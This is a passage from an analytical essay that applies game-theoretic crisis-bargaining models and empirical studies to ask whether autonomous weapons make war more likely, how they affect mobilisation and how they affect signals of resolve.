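If machines multiply all the possible costs on both sides by the same fraction, the challenger's best gamble shrinks by that fraction and the chance of war stays the same, even if some costs are more likely than others. Fearon's appendix shows that, for a broad family of distributions of B's cost, lowering only the challenger's cost, c_A, never reduces its demand. If c_A is small enough, some risk of war always remains. The upper limit on that risk depends on the distribution. With equally likely costs, it is 50%, reached when c_A falls to zero.

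The formula for the probability of war does not include the challenger's chance of winning, *p*. If the challenger's machines are better as well as cheaper, it raises its demand by exactly the increase in *p*. The defender is just as likely to accept as before, because it now expects to do worse in a war. This holds if states care only about average outcomes. If they dislike risk, a shift in power can change the probability of war.

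The result for a defender that automates alone is much less robust. Cutting *C* lowers the defender's cost, but it also reduces the challenger's uncertainty, because the possible costs now run from 0 to 0.20 instead of 0 to 0.30. Machines might lower the cost without reducing that uncertainty. Suppose the defender's cost lies between 0.10 and 0.40, where 0.10 is a loss that any war would bring, and the challenger's cost is 0.15. The same calculation gives an 8% chance of war. If machines remove only that certain loss of 0.10, the possible costs run from 0 to 0.30 and the chance of war rises to 25%. The challenger lowers its demand by only half as much as the defender's cost has fallen, so more defenders refuse.

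Whether the defender's machines make war less likely therefore depends partly on whether they make the defender's costs easier to guess. Voters' reaction to deaths is probably harder to predict than the price of lost equipment, which is a reason to expect machines to make war less likely. But a force that has never fought also adds uncertainty.

Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, show that a model with a single demand can represent many longer negotiations. When only one side has private information, the risk of war and the terms reached in a wide range of negotiations with counter-offers, concessions and delays match those of some single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Two defenders that both settle must receive the same terms, because otherwise the one with the worse deal would copy the other's behaviour. Defenders fight if those terms are not good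 enough for them. Fey and Kenkel also looked at past crises and found no statistically significant link between ultimatums and war. Their proof does not cover crises in which a move during the bargaining changes the value of war itself, as a surprise attack does.

Hidden costs alone do not make war unavoidable. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, point out that an arbitrator could propose a split that matches the odds of winning, with a share of *p* for A and 1 − *p* for B. Since war costs something, both would accept, whatever their private costs. The challenger need not choose this offer, and the formula gives the risk of war when the challenger sets the terms.

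The arbitrator's proposal works only if both sides know *p*. When each has private information about its own strength, Fey and Ramsay prove that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if the total cost of war is below a certain threshold. The threshold is the sum of the strongest possible challenger's and the strongest possible defender's expected chances of winning, minus 1. If each expects to win 60% of the time, the threshold is 0.2. If crewed forces cost each side 0.15 of the prize's value, the total is 0.30, so a guaranteed peace may be possible. If machines cut each side's cost to 0.05, the total falls to 0.10, which is below the threshold. Each of the strongest types would then want at least 0.55 of the prize, and together those shares exceed the whole.

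When strength is hidden, the level of costs matters as well as the ratio. Equal cuts can then make guaranteed peace impossible, though they are harmless when only costs are hidden. This is more worrying for weapons with little combat record, since each side will know more about its own software than about its opponent's.

### Which states end up fighting

A separate line of work compares stronger and weaker versions of the same state within a single crisis. *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Banks 1990) studies disputes in which one side has private information about what it would gain from war. It proves that the more this side would gain, the more likely war is, and the better the side's terms are if the dispute is settled. The proof rests on the condition that no version of the state can do better by imitating another, so it holds regardless of who makes offers or in what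 order.

Fey and Ramsay extended the result to disputes in which neither side knows the other's cost of fighting. If the balance of power is fixed and both sides know it, then in any such bargaining game a state with a lower private cost faces at least as high a risk of war as it would with a higher one. If each side is unsure of the other's strength, the weakest possible versions of a state never fight, the strongest always do, and the risk for those in between need not rise steadily with strength. Any of these groups may be empty.

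In the table, the chance of war falls when only the defender's cost of fighting falls, because the challenger knows about the change and asks for less. If the change is secret, the challenger doesn't adjust its demand. With crewed forces, the challenger in the table asks for 0.075 more than its chance of winning, and a defender whose cost is 0.10 accepts. If that defender had secretly replaced enough crews to bring its cost down to 0.05, it would face the same demand and fight. Secret automation therefore raises the risk of war more reliably than automation that the opponent can see.

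Banks's result also assumes that a crisis ends either in a settlement or in full-scale war. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) adds limited uses of force, such as cyberattacks and drone strikes. In one of its examples, the defender with the higher payoff from war is the one that avoids it. A weak defender would get 0.05 from limited force and 0.1 from war, so it goes to war, while a strong defender would get 0.3 from limited force and 0.2 from war, so it chooses limited force. Kenkel and Schram compare this with Israel's strike on a Syrian nuclear reactor. Israel had a covert way to disable Syria's air defences that would have helped it in a full-scale war, but used it for a single raid. They also note that Banks's result may not hold under other forms of uncertainty, as in Slantchev's work.

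Autonomous weapons could help with both raids and full-scale wars. If they help more with raids, a state that buys them may use force more often but fight fewer full-scale wars.

### Will autonomous weapons bring more wars?

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a position paper without a formal model, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that autonomous weapons will make war more likely. They reason that when machines replace soldiers, leaders suffer less political damage from attacking and so attack more readily. This reduces opposition at home to wars of aggression against much weaker states, and it encourages states of similar strength to start small conflicts that could grow into large ones. They add that more frequent wars can increase total deaths even if each war kills fewer people.

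The step about weaker opponents fits the bargaining model well, since it corresponds to the case where only the challenger automates and the chance of war rises from 25% to 42%. Counting only wars would also seem to understate the harm, because in the other 58% of crises the defender gives way and the challenger takes 0.625 of the prize, instead of the 0.575 it would have taken before automating.

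Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect weaker states to respond with terrorism, assassinations and attacks on civilians, because they can no longer deter an aggressor by killing its soldiers. In the model, such attacks would restore part of the challenger's cost of war. If the challenger expected them, war would be less likely, but more of the harm would fall on civilians if war came.

The step about similar opponents needs more support, because if both sides automate and their costs fall in proportion, the chance of war stays at 25%. For it to rise, the challenger must save more than the defender, or lower costs must combine with doubt about who would win. Both conditions are plausible. When only the challenger automates, the extra wars cancel the whole reduction in expected losses, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear, but most of the reduction remains when both sides automate.

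Fearon's model contains only peace and full-scale war, so it does not cover the small conflicts that concern Simmons-Edler and colleagues. They expect limited force to lead to war, whereas in Kenkel and Schram's model it can take the place of one. Kenkel and Schram's examples end once a state has used limited force, so they cannot show whether war would follow.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that the danger does not depend on how much control people keep over the weapons, as long as machines replace soldiers on the battlefield. This is also true in the model, because c_A is the same whether software or a distant operator picks the target, provided the losses are the same. Requiring people to approve each strike would therefore not change the chance of war. Their main proposal, keeping a significant number of soldiers in the field, would raise the cost of fighting again. With the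 table's numbers, applying it to the challenger would lower the chance of war from 42% to 25%. Applying it only to the defender, while the challenger automated freely, would leave the chance at 42%, higher than if the defender had automated too.

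## What changes when mobilising becomes cheap?

In Fearon's model, the two states bargain with forces already in place, and neither can change its chance of winning. In a real crisis, governments can change their chances by mobilising, which can be expensive.

Slantchev's *Military Threats* gives examples of what mobilisation costs. By May 1982 Britain had mobilised about 22,000 people and more than 70 ships to retake the Falkland Islands, at an estimated cost of more than half a billion dollars, or at least $275,000 for each of the 1,800 islanders. Israel's general staff estimated that staying ready for war in 1967 cost about $20 million a day. After a terrorist attack on its parliament in December 2001, India spent about £1.1 billion moving more than half a million troops towards Pakistan. No war followed, but 800 Indian soldiers died in accidents.

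Keeping a force deployed also costs money. The American deployment to Saudi Arabia averaged $28.9 million a day in August 1990. When the United States doubled the force, critics said it could not afford to "settle down for a long haul", so sanctions would have too little time to work and war would become more likely. Stored machines cost much less to keep waiting than deployed soldiers, and they have no morale to maintain. A defender that relied on them could afford to wait longer, which would give diplomacy more time. But cheap forces also change what each side is willing to risk.

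### A crisis in which both sides choose their forces

In Slantchev's 2005 model, the defender itself holds the territory, which is worth 0.6 to it, and both sides know this. The territory's worth to the challenger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the challenger knows the true value. The crisis has four steps:

1. The defender chooses how much to mobilise. If it mobilises nothing, it gives up the territory.
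2. The challenger sees the defender's force and either leaves the territory alone or mobilises a force of its own.
3. The defender sees the challenger's force and concedes, attacks or holds its ground.
4. If the defender holds its ground, the challenger backs down or attacks.

Each side pays for its force when it mobilises, and also pays its fighting cost if war breaks out. The side that attacks first, side *i*, beats side *j* with probability

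λm_i / (λm_i + m_j)

where m_i and m_j are the sizes of the two forces. The Greek letter λ (lambda) measures how much attacking first helps. If λ is 1, it makes no difference, and a side's chance of winning is simply its share of the total force. A force of 0.3 then beats a force of 0.1 three times out of four. Slantchev's examples set λ at 0.99, so the defender never strikes first.

A bigger force makes war more attractive to its owner and less attractive to the other side. The outcome then depends on how much the defender mobilises at the start.

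If the defender mobilises little, the challenger can cheaply assemble a force strong enough that the defender would rather concede than fight. Challengers that want the territory enough all mobilise exactly that amount, and the defender concedes without a war. Slantchev calls this assured compellence.

If the defender mobilises more, a challenger needs a larger force to make it concede. The states that care least about the territory make no challenge. Those that care most still mobilise enough to win a concession. Those in between are unwilling to mobilise that much, so they mobilise a smaller force and attack. This is the risk-of-war outcome.

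If the defender mobilises heavily, even the most motivated challenger finds neither option worthwhile and leaves the territory alone. This outcome, called assured deterrence, is the safest for the defender, but the defender will often accept a less safe one because of the cost of mobilising.

### When fighting becomes cheaper

Slantchev gives the defender's mobilisation and payoff in his two worked examples and mentions a case between them. The defender's own fighting cost is 0.2 in all three cases.

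| Outcome | Challenger's fighting cost 0.35 | Challenger's fighting cost 0.25 | Challenger's fighting cost 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender mobilises | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Defender concedes | 67% | Under 1% | 45% |
| War | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Defender's average payoff | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The defender does steadily worse as war becomes easier for the challenger, but nothing else in the table changes steadily. When the challenger's cost falls from 0.35 to 0.25, the defender mobilises seven times as much and almost never has to concede. When the cost falls further to 0.01, the defender halves its force, concedes nearly half the time and sometimes fights.

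At a mobilisation cost of 0.35, the defender keeps a small force and gambles that the challenger doesn't care much about the territory. If the challenger mobilises, the defender concedes, because about 87% of the challengers that mobilise would attack if it held its ground. The other 13% are bluffing and would back down. At 0.25, the defender can spend 0.50 to make deterrence nearly certain and still be better off. At 0.01, deterring every challenger would cost more than the territory is worth to the defender.

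An example shows how the wars in the last column start. Suppose a challenger values the territory at 0.5 and the defender has mobilised 0.25. The challenger could force a concession by mobilising about 0.505, but that is slightly more than the territory is worth to it. If it instead mobilised about 0.103 and attacked, it would have a 29% chance of winning, for an average gain of 0.145. Subtracting the costs of its force and the fighting leaves about 0.03, which is better than nothing.

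After seeing this small force, the defender must choose whether to concede or fight. Either way, it cannot recover the 0.25 it spent on mobilising. Conceding gains it nothing more. Fighting gives it a 71% chance of keeping territory worth 0.6, which leaves an expected gain of about 0.23 after subtracting 0.2 for the war, so it fights. By then, each side knows that the other will fight, and neither backs down.

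If the defender had known from the start how much this challenger valued the territory, it would have mobilised about 0.37, and the challenger would have been deterred. Mobilising 0.25 is the better gamble when the defender does not know the challenger's valuation.

Slantchev points out that the states in his model cannot compromise, so it does not explain why they fail to find a deal that both prefer to war. Some of the wars in the last column might end in a settlement if the two sides could divide the territory.

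Cutting the defender's own fighting cost also has uneven effects. In another set of simulations, Slantchev makes the territory worth almost 1 to the defender and sets the challenger's cost at 0.10. A defender with a very high fighting cost keeps a small force and often concedes. At somewhat lower costs, it mobilises enormous forces to avoid both war and concession. Below about 0.35, it becomes more willing to fight and mobilises less, and the chance of war rises as its cost falls further. A defender that replaces its crews with autonomous weapons could therefore move from conceding often to keeping the peace with very large forces, and then to keeping smaller forces and running a higher risk of war.

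The models give different results when the costs of fighting fall for both sides. In Fearon's model, cutting both sides' costs by the same proportion leaves the chance of war unchanged, because the challenger asks for less when the defender becomes readier to fight. In the simulations in Slantchev's *Military Threats*, war is much more likely when both sides have low costs of fighting than when both have high costs, whatever the balance of power. The results probably differ because the challenger in Slantchev's model can only demand everything or nothing, so it cannot ask for less.

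In those simulations, a change in one side's cost of fighting can raise or lower the risk of war. When the defender starts with a 13% chance of winning and fighting is expensive for both sides, the risk of war is 24%. If fighting becomes cheap for the challenger alone, the risk drops to 8% because the defender makes fewer threats. The province is no safer, since the defender gives up more often.

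### When forces become cheaper

These examples all change the cost of fighting but not the cost of a force, because one unit of strength always costs one unit of value. Machines could change that cost, and the formula for winning shows the effect.

The chance of winning depends only on the ratio between the two forces. If machines halve the cost of military strength for both sides, each can buy twice the force for the same money. The ratio stays the same, and so do the payoffs and the chance of war, even though each side has twice as many weapons at the border.

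Reducing the cost of military strength for one side has larger effects. The table applies the formulas in Slantchev's 2005 article to his example in which the challenger's fighting cost is 0.01, changing only the cost of strength.

| Price of a unit of strength | Defender spends | Territory left alone | Defender concedes | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | 0.25 | 36% | 45% | 19% |
| Half price for both sides | 0.25 | 36% | 45% | 19% |
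| Half price for the challenger only | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Half price for the defender only | 0.24 | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| Quarter price for the defender only | 0.20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If mobilisation costs are halved for the challenger alone, the defender gives up the territory at once, because any force it could afford would be too weak to justify the expense. This avoids war, but the defender no longer keeps its promise to protect the territory.

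If the price of mobilising halves for the defender alone, the defender spends about the same as before and gets almost twice the force. No challenger can then afford to make it concede. The challengers that used to fight no longer challenge, and neither do about a fifth of those that used to win a concession. The other four-fifths of that second group, which value the territory most, go to war. The chance of war nearly doubles, although the defender is much better off. At a quarter of the original price, the defender can afford a force that deters every challenger, and the chance of war falls to zero.

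Making mobilisation cheaper for the defender can first replace concessions with wars, and then prevent wars once the price is low enough. In this example, the defender does almost equally well with a small force or a large one at the original price, so a price cut of just 1% makes it prefer the larger force and raises the chance of war to about 40%. The chance of war reaches zero when the price is about 30% of the original. The order of these results matters more than the exact percentages, which mean little.

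*Military Threats* gives both states standing forces at the start of a crisis but lets only the defender add to them. In this model, halving the price of mobilisation has exactly the same effect as halving both sides' standing forces, because either change doubles the strength that the same money buys relative to existing forces. Slantchev's simulations of lightly and heavily armed states therefore also show what happens when the defender can mobilise cheaply or only at great expense, though he presents them as findings about armament levels.

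In one set of simulations, the territory matters more to the defender than to the challenger, fighting costs are low, and the defender has about a 45% chance of winning before it mobilises. With normal standing forces, the challenger starts a crisis about half the time. It does so almost 70% of the time if those forces are twice as large, which is equivalent to doubling the cost of mobilisation, and never if they are half as large. In most of the study's simulations, cheaper mobilisation would mean fewer challenges and less war.

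When the challenger starts out much stronger, however, cheap mobilisation makes war more likely, because some defenders that would have conceded now find it worthwhile to fight but cannot afford a force that would make the challenger back down. The half-price defender in the table is in the same position.

In one of the book's numerical examples, war gives way to peace once the price of force has fallen by about 35%. The territory is worth 22 to each side, both start with 2.5 units of force, and war would cost the defender 12 and the challenger 2. To make the challenger back down, the defender would have to add 31.67 units, which would cost more than the territory is worth. It instead adds 2.42 units and fights, for an average gain of 0.17. If each unit cost half as much, the larger force would cost about 15.8 and leave the defender a gain of 6.2, compared with about 2 from fighting, so the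 defender would buy it and the challenger would back down.

### Whether the defender comes at all

The defender in the running example must first decide whether to send its forces across an ocean. Suppose it has an even chance of winning, so war would bring it 0.5 of the province's value before costs. With a crewed force, mobilising would cost 0.2 and fighting 0.4. If the defender expects the challenger to fight, it would lose 0.1 by sending its forces, so it keeps them at home.

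Cutting either the mobilisation cost to 0.05 or the fighting cost to 0.25 would change the challenger's decision, because it would then gain 0.05 by coming and fighting. The two reductions are worth the same to the challenger before the ships leave, but they have different effects once the force has landed. The table gives the bargaining range as the challenger's share of the province, assuming war would cost the challenger 0.15.

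| Force | Mobilisation cost | Fighting cost | Gain from coming and fighting | Gain from fighting once there | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Cheaper to mobilise | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Cheaper to fight with | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 to 0.75 |

Once the force is in the province, the defender cannot recover the mobilisation cost, so that cost no longer affects whether it fights. Lowering the mobilisation cost does not change the bargaining range. Lowering the fighting cost makes the defender more willing to fight and narrows the range from 0.55 to 0.40.

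Whether the narrower range helps the defender depends on who makes the offer. If the challenger makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it can ask for 0.90 of the province when only the defender's mobilisation costs have fallen, but only 0.75 when the defender's fighting costs have fallen. If the defender makes the offer, it gives up 0.35 in both cases. Cheap mobilisation gets the defender to the province, but the challenger can still demand a large share because the defender would suffer as much as before in a war.

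In *Military Threats*, a defender carries out its threat if its chance of winning is at least its fighting cost minus the political cost of backing down, all divided by the value of the territory. The amount it spent on mobilising is not part of this condition, but mobilisation affects the decision by raising the chance of winning. However cheap mobilising becomes, the defender will not fight if the cost of fighting exceeds its expected gain plus the political cost of backing down.

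The defender might still send the crewed force, despite its mobilisation cost of 0.2, if the force's arrival could end the crisis. The defender would then keep the whole province and lose only the 0.2. It should send the force if it thinks the chance of the challenger backing down is above about one in nine. If the mobilisation cost is 0.05, it should send a force even when it is certain that the challenger will fight. A low mobilisation cost therefore matters most to a defender that expects the challenger to fight anyway. It also means the challenger may learn less about the defender's resolve from seeing the force arrive.

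### Should a defender make mobilisation cheaper?

The RAND dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, submitted in August 2023 and published in July 2026, recommends lowering mobilisation costs rather than fighting costs. It includes a game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. According to its abstract, autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving a side's prospects of success, lowering the economic costs of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is guaranteed, but each would give America's competitors slightly more reason to use force against a third country.

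The dissertation considers lower mobilisation costs together with better prospects of winning because both would make American commitments easier to believe. The separate province example also suggests that lower costs can make a commitment more credible. A defender across an ocean may fail to come simply because coming is expensive, and lowering that cost removes the obstacle without shrinking the range of peaceful settlements.

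Geography is another reason to prefer cheaper mobilisation. The challenger is next door and has little to ship, so cheaper transport would save the defender much more. But both sides could use machines that make fighting cheaper, and a challenger that saved more than the defender would make larger demands and go to war more often.

But the price table shows that a partial cut in mobilisation costs can be dangerous. When the cost was halved for the defender alone, the territory was left alone more often, but war was more likely because the defender stopped conceding. A government that cares mainly about keeping its promise might accept that, but one that cares mainly about avoiding war would need a larger cut or a smaller promise.

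Autonomous weapons are also poorly suited to following the advice, because removing crews lowers the cost of fighting as well as the cost of mobilising. Other measures lower mobilisation costs and leave the cost of fighting almost unchanged. For example, the defender could store a crewed division's tanks in the province and fly in the crews during a crisis. It would save on shipping but still risk as many lives in a war, and storing the tanks would add to its peacetime costs.

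### Mobilising in case deterrence fails

A defender may have good reason to mobilise even if it doubts that the challenger will back down, because mobilising also prepares it for war. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, uses this point to question the common view that sunk-cost signals such as mobilisation are less efficient than tied-hands signals such as a public promise. That view values the spending only as a signal and leaves out its value as a hedge against the failure of deterrence. In the dissertation's model, the hedge is worth more when the forces add more to the state's power in war, when the state is pessimistic about deterrence and when it dislikes risk. The dissertation applies this reasoning to the Berlin Crisis and to NATO's intervention in Kosovo.

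Suppose, as an invented example, that a defender values a province at 1 and would fight for it whether or not it had mobilised. Mobilising raises its chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.5, so it is worth 0.3 if war comes and nothing if it does not. If mobilising costs 0.2, it is worthwhile only when the defender thinks war is at least 67% likely. If it costs 0.05, that threshold falls to 17%, and the defender would mobilise in many crises that it expects to end peacefully. Public promises would still cost less when they worked, but they would not help the defender win if they failed.

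The challenger will see these precautions and must consider how they will affect its own position. *Military Mobilization and Commitment Problems* (Tarar, 2013) examines a model in which neither side has private information and one side makes a single offer. In this model, war occurs only if mobilisation shifts the balance of power by more than the bargaining surplus (the width of the bargaining range), creating a commitment problem.

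Cheaper fighting and cheaper mobilisation both make it easier for a mobilisation to shift the odds by more than the total cost of war, at which point no deal is possible. If war would cost the two sides 0.30 of the province's value in total, a mobilisation that shifted the odds by 0.20 would leave room for a deal. If machines cut the total cost to 0.10, the same mobilisation would lead to war. Cheaper mobilisation would not change the cost of war, but it would let a state shift the odds further for the same money. A force that was cheaper both to mobilise and to fight with would therefore raise the danger in both ways.

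## Can a force without crews show resolve?

When the defender's force lands in the province, the challenger has to judge how well it could fight and how much the defender's government wants to keep its promise. A large force of people who might die helps the challenger judge both. If sending machines is cheap and risks nobody's life, a government that doesn't intend to fight could send them too.

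### Why a believable threat has to cost something

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) analysed how leaders can convince an opponent by sinking costs or tying their hands. He found that leaders never bluff with either signal in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. No leader pays for a deployment or makes a public commitment and then gives way when the opponent attacks.

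A simplified calculation, not Fearon's own, shows the logic for sunk costs. Let *v* be the province's value to the defender, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Only the defender knows *v*. The defender wins a war with probability *p* and loses *c* by fighting, so it will fight if *p* × *v* > *c*, or equivalently if *v* > *c*/*p*.

1. A defender that would not fight values the province at less than *c*/*p*. A bluff can win it the province at most, so it will never spend *c*/*p* on one.
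2. A defender that would fight can spend *c*/*p* and, if the challenger then leaves, keep the province for a gain of *v* − *c*/*p*. Fighting would bring it *p* × *v* − *c*, which is less.
3. A challenger that sees the defender spend *c*/*p* can therefore conclude that it would fight.

If the defender has an even chance of winning and fighting costs 0.4, it must spend 0.8 to show resolve. Spending 0.3 would be much weaker evidence, because a defender that valued the province at 0.5 and did not intend to fight for it could also spend 0.3.

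Now suppose the defender values the province at 0.7 and ties its hands instead. War would bring it 0.35 − 0.4, a loss of 0.05, so it would rather give up the province. But if its president publicly promises to fight, and breaking the promise would lose 0.1 in votes and reputation, the defender would rather fight than give way. If the challenger stays at home, the defender loses nothing by having made the promise, whereas a sunk cost of 0.8 would have been more than the province was worth. If the challenger comes anyway, the two sides fight a war that the defender would otherwise have avoided by conceding. Fearon likewise found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

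Fearon noted that the logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case. In Slantchev's 2005 model, for instance, some challengers bluff by mobilising even though they would then back down. One reason may be that governments cannot always choose how much a signal costs.

### When the signal is too cheap

Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), give an example of a signal with a fixed cost. A state can threaten its opponent or leave things as they are. Its payoff is 0 if it leaves things as they are, 10 if it gets its way and −10 if it backs down. If the opponent resists, a tough state fights and a weak one backs down. If making the threat costs a weak state 11, it never does so, because even success would leave it 1 worse off. If the threat costs 7, a successful bluff earns it 3, so it bluffs some of the time.

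The opponent cannot tell bluffs from real threats, so it has to resist often enough to make bluffing unattractive. If it starts with enough doubt about whether the state is tough, it resists a fraction (10 − cost)/20 of threats, where the cost is what a threat costs a weak state, up to 10. It therefore resists 15% of threats when the cost is 7 and half of them when the cost is zero.

War follows when the opponent resists a tough state. Cutting the cost of a threat from 7 to 1 raises the rate of resistance from 15% to 45%, which makes war three times as likely. The extra wars happen because the opponent resists more threats, including those from tough states. Weak states bluff no more often than before.

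The main worry about using autonomous forces to show resolve is that a challenger that knows the defender's machines cost little to send has more reason to test whether the defender means to fight. But the example changes only the cost of making the threat, whereas machines can also lower the cost of carrying it out.

### Cheap to start and cheap to continue

The Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart has argued that cheap fighting makes threats more believable. Zegart (2014) suggested that drones might make cheap signals more effective than costly ones such as putting "boots on the ground". In a later article, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, she argues that drones can sustain a long conflict, make precise punishment certain and change the relative costs of war.

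Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015) quotes her view that the true test of resolve is now sustaining combat, because adversaries used to count on public pressure to bring American troops home. She expected artificial intelligence and autonomous refuelling to let drones keep fighting until victory. This part of the argument applies equally to autonomous weapons. A low mobilisation cost may therefore matter little to a challenger that plans to outlast the defender, because it cares more about the burden on the defender in the tenth month of war than in the first week.

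The argument works best when only one side has drones, because a challenger with its own drone factories can keep fighting too. According to Stanford's account of the research, drones will enable low-cost but highly credible threats against states and groups that have none.

Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and concluded that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed, and that states can use drones to show resolve in new ways. Officers know more than most people about how militaries judge threats, but their survey answers may not match the advice they would give a government in a real crisis.

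Grieco and Hutto, however, concluded that armed drones are poor instruments of coercion in counterterrorism, according to Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021). Drones do heavy damage to terrorist groups, but they make it harder to send clear and credible threats and to assure a group that restraint will follow if it complies. Part of the difficulty may be that an attacker that can strike for years at little cost has little reason to stop. The problem is smaller for a defender that only wants to keep the challenger out of the province, since its machines can stay idle as long as the border is quiet.

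### Weak opponents and strong ones

Sterbenz and Trager agree with Zegart that threats are more credible when fighting costs less, but they expect states to go on sending costly signals. In their view, a signal only has to be costly in proportion to the expected cost of war, so if autonomous weapons make war less costly, a less costly deployment can be convincing.

The earlier calculation can test this. In the table, the defender has an even chance of winning, and the value it places on the province is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The costs are invented. The last column includes only defenders that would pay for the deployment if they were sure it would make the challenger leave, so it shows the largest possible share of bluffers.

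| Force and opponent | Mobilisation cost | Fighting cost | Spending that no bluffer would match | Defenders that would not fight, before any deployment | Defenders that would not fight, among those willing to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed force | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 80% | 75% |
| Autonomous force, weak opponent | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20% | 16% |
| Autonomous force, strong opponent | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 80% | 79% |

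Mobilising the crewed force costs a quarter of what it would take to rule out bluffing. The same is true of the autonomous force against a weak opponent, because mobilising and fighting have become cheaper by the same proportion. This supports Sterbenz and Trager. But the deployment itself changes the challenger's estimate of the defender's resolve by only a few percentage points. The challenger believes the threat mainly because fighting would cost the defender little, which is Zegart's explanation.

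A strong opponent can still damage the defender's cities and bases, so autonomous weapons make mobilising cheaper but not fighting. The deployment therefore costs only a sixteenth of what it would take to rule out bluffing. In Sterbenz and Trager's extreme example of two nuclear powers, sending cheap machines would not show that a government was willing to risk nuclear attack. They expect states in this position to keep making expensive preparations and putting soldiers at risk. They also argue that a government's willingness to risk deaths in battle will become a stronger signal as such deaths become rarer.

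Cheap weapons may also make it harder for strong states to convince weak ones that they will act. Sterbenz and Trager point out that private diplomatic warnings usually convince because they carry a risk, such as prompting the other side to arm or find allies. A state that could easily win risks little by issuing a warning, so its warning is less convincing. They expect such states to rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats. Concern for reputation limits a government's choices across many disputes, and if both sides want to protect theirs, both have an extra reason to fight.

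Sterbenz and Trager also expect strong states to make threats over smaller matters. In the table's terms, a defender that values a province at 0.3 would not fight for it with crews, because an even chance of winning is worth 0.15 and fighting costs 0.40. With machines, fighting costs 0.10, so it would fight. They suggest that American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen may partly reflect this change, but leave testing that to later research. More threats need not mean more wars, since in Fearon's 1995 model the weaker side may respond by offering better terms.

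### Whether exposed soldiers deter

The claim that a strong opponent will respect exposed soldiers goes back to Schelling's account of the Western garrison in Berlin. The garrison was far too small to stop the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote of its soldiers, "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that their deaths would leave Washington no graceful way to back down, and that this kept the Soviets from attacking.

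Reiter and Poast (2021) argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* that deaths do not reliably push a government into war. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, the public did not demand a wider intervention, and the United States eventually withdrew from both. In 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. Reiter and Poast also point out that Soviet and East German archives show no plan to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there may have had nothing to deter.

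Survey evidence mostly supports their doubts. Musgrave and Ward ran survey experiments with Americans and concluded in *The tripwire effect* (2023) that the effect is at best far weaker than analysts and policymakers commonly assume. In *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?*, Ward and Musgrave found that support for American intervention depended most on expected costs and battlefield outcomes. This fits Zegart's argument better than Schelling's, because machines could make a war look less costly and easier to win. But Reiter and Poast also cite work by Michael Tomz in which respondents disapproved more strongly of a president who failed to carry out a threat when they read that 20 Americans had died. Deaths may therefore do more to hold leaders to threats they have already made than to create demand for war.

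Reiter and Poast's other objection is that an attacker may expect to win before help arrives. Once it holds the ground, retaking it becomes harder and the defender may accept the loss. They compare two of Stalin's decisions about Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked him to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, plus a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September 1949 the North Koreans estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans were left. In April 1950, persuaded that the war would be over within days, Stalin agreed.

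The case is not conclusive, because Stalin had also come to see political advantages in a Korean war, and Reiter and Poast do not claim that the American withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion. But the United States did fight in 1950, so deterrence did not fail for lack of American resolve. Stalin had expected to win too quickly for that resolve to matter.

If Reiter and Poast are right, having no crews is less of a handicap. An autonomous force has no soldiers whose deaths would be seen as heroic, but a large enough one in the province could slow an invasion until reinforcements came. A few dozen machines would be too few to do this. Reiter and Poast also found that extra forces help less when they are in the wrong place or the attacker is willing to fight a long war.

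Evidence on past deployments suggests that, to show resolve, machines should be hard to remove as well as numerous. In *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020) found the clearest evidence of deterrence for heavy ground forces, especially when stationed near a potential adversary but not on its border. They found little, if any, evidence for air and naval forces, according to Stars and Stripes' *Armor units outperform airborne, Air Force and Navy in deterring aggression overseas*. According to The National Interest's *A New Study Says If You Want to Prevent a War Send Tanks*, they suggest that these forces show less commitment because a government can easily move them, but allow that the effects of mobile forces may be harder to measure.

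By contrast, research cited in a Breaking Defense opinion article (2020) found that permanent bases did little to deter aggression, while sending an aircraft carrier group or a large ground force during a crisis was effective. Governments may send carriers mainly to crises they care about, which would make the ships look more effective than they are. Autonomous aircraft that can fly in quickly can also leave quickly, so machines kept in the province with guards and mechanics would probably show more commitment.

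### Costs that war would repay

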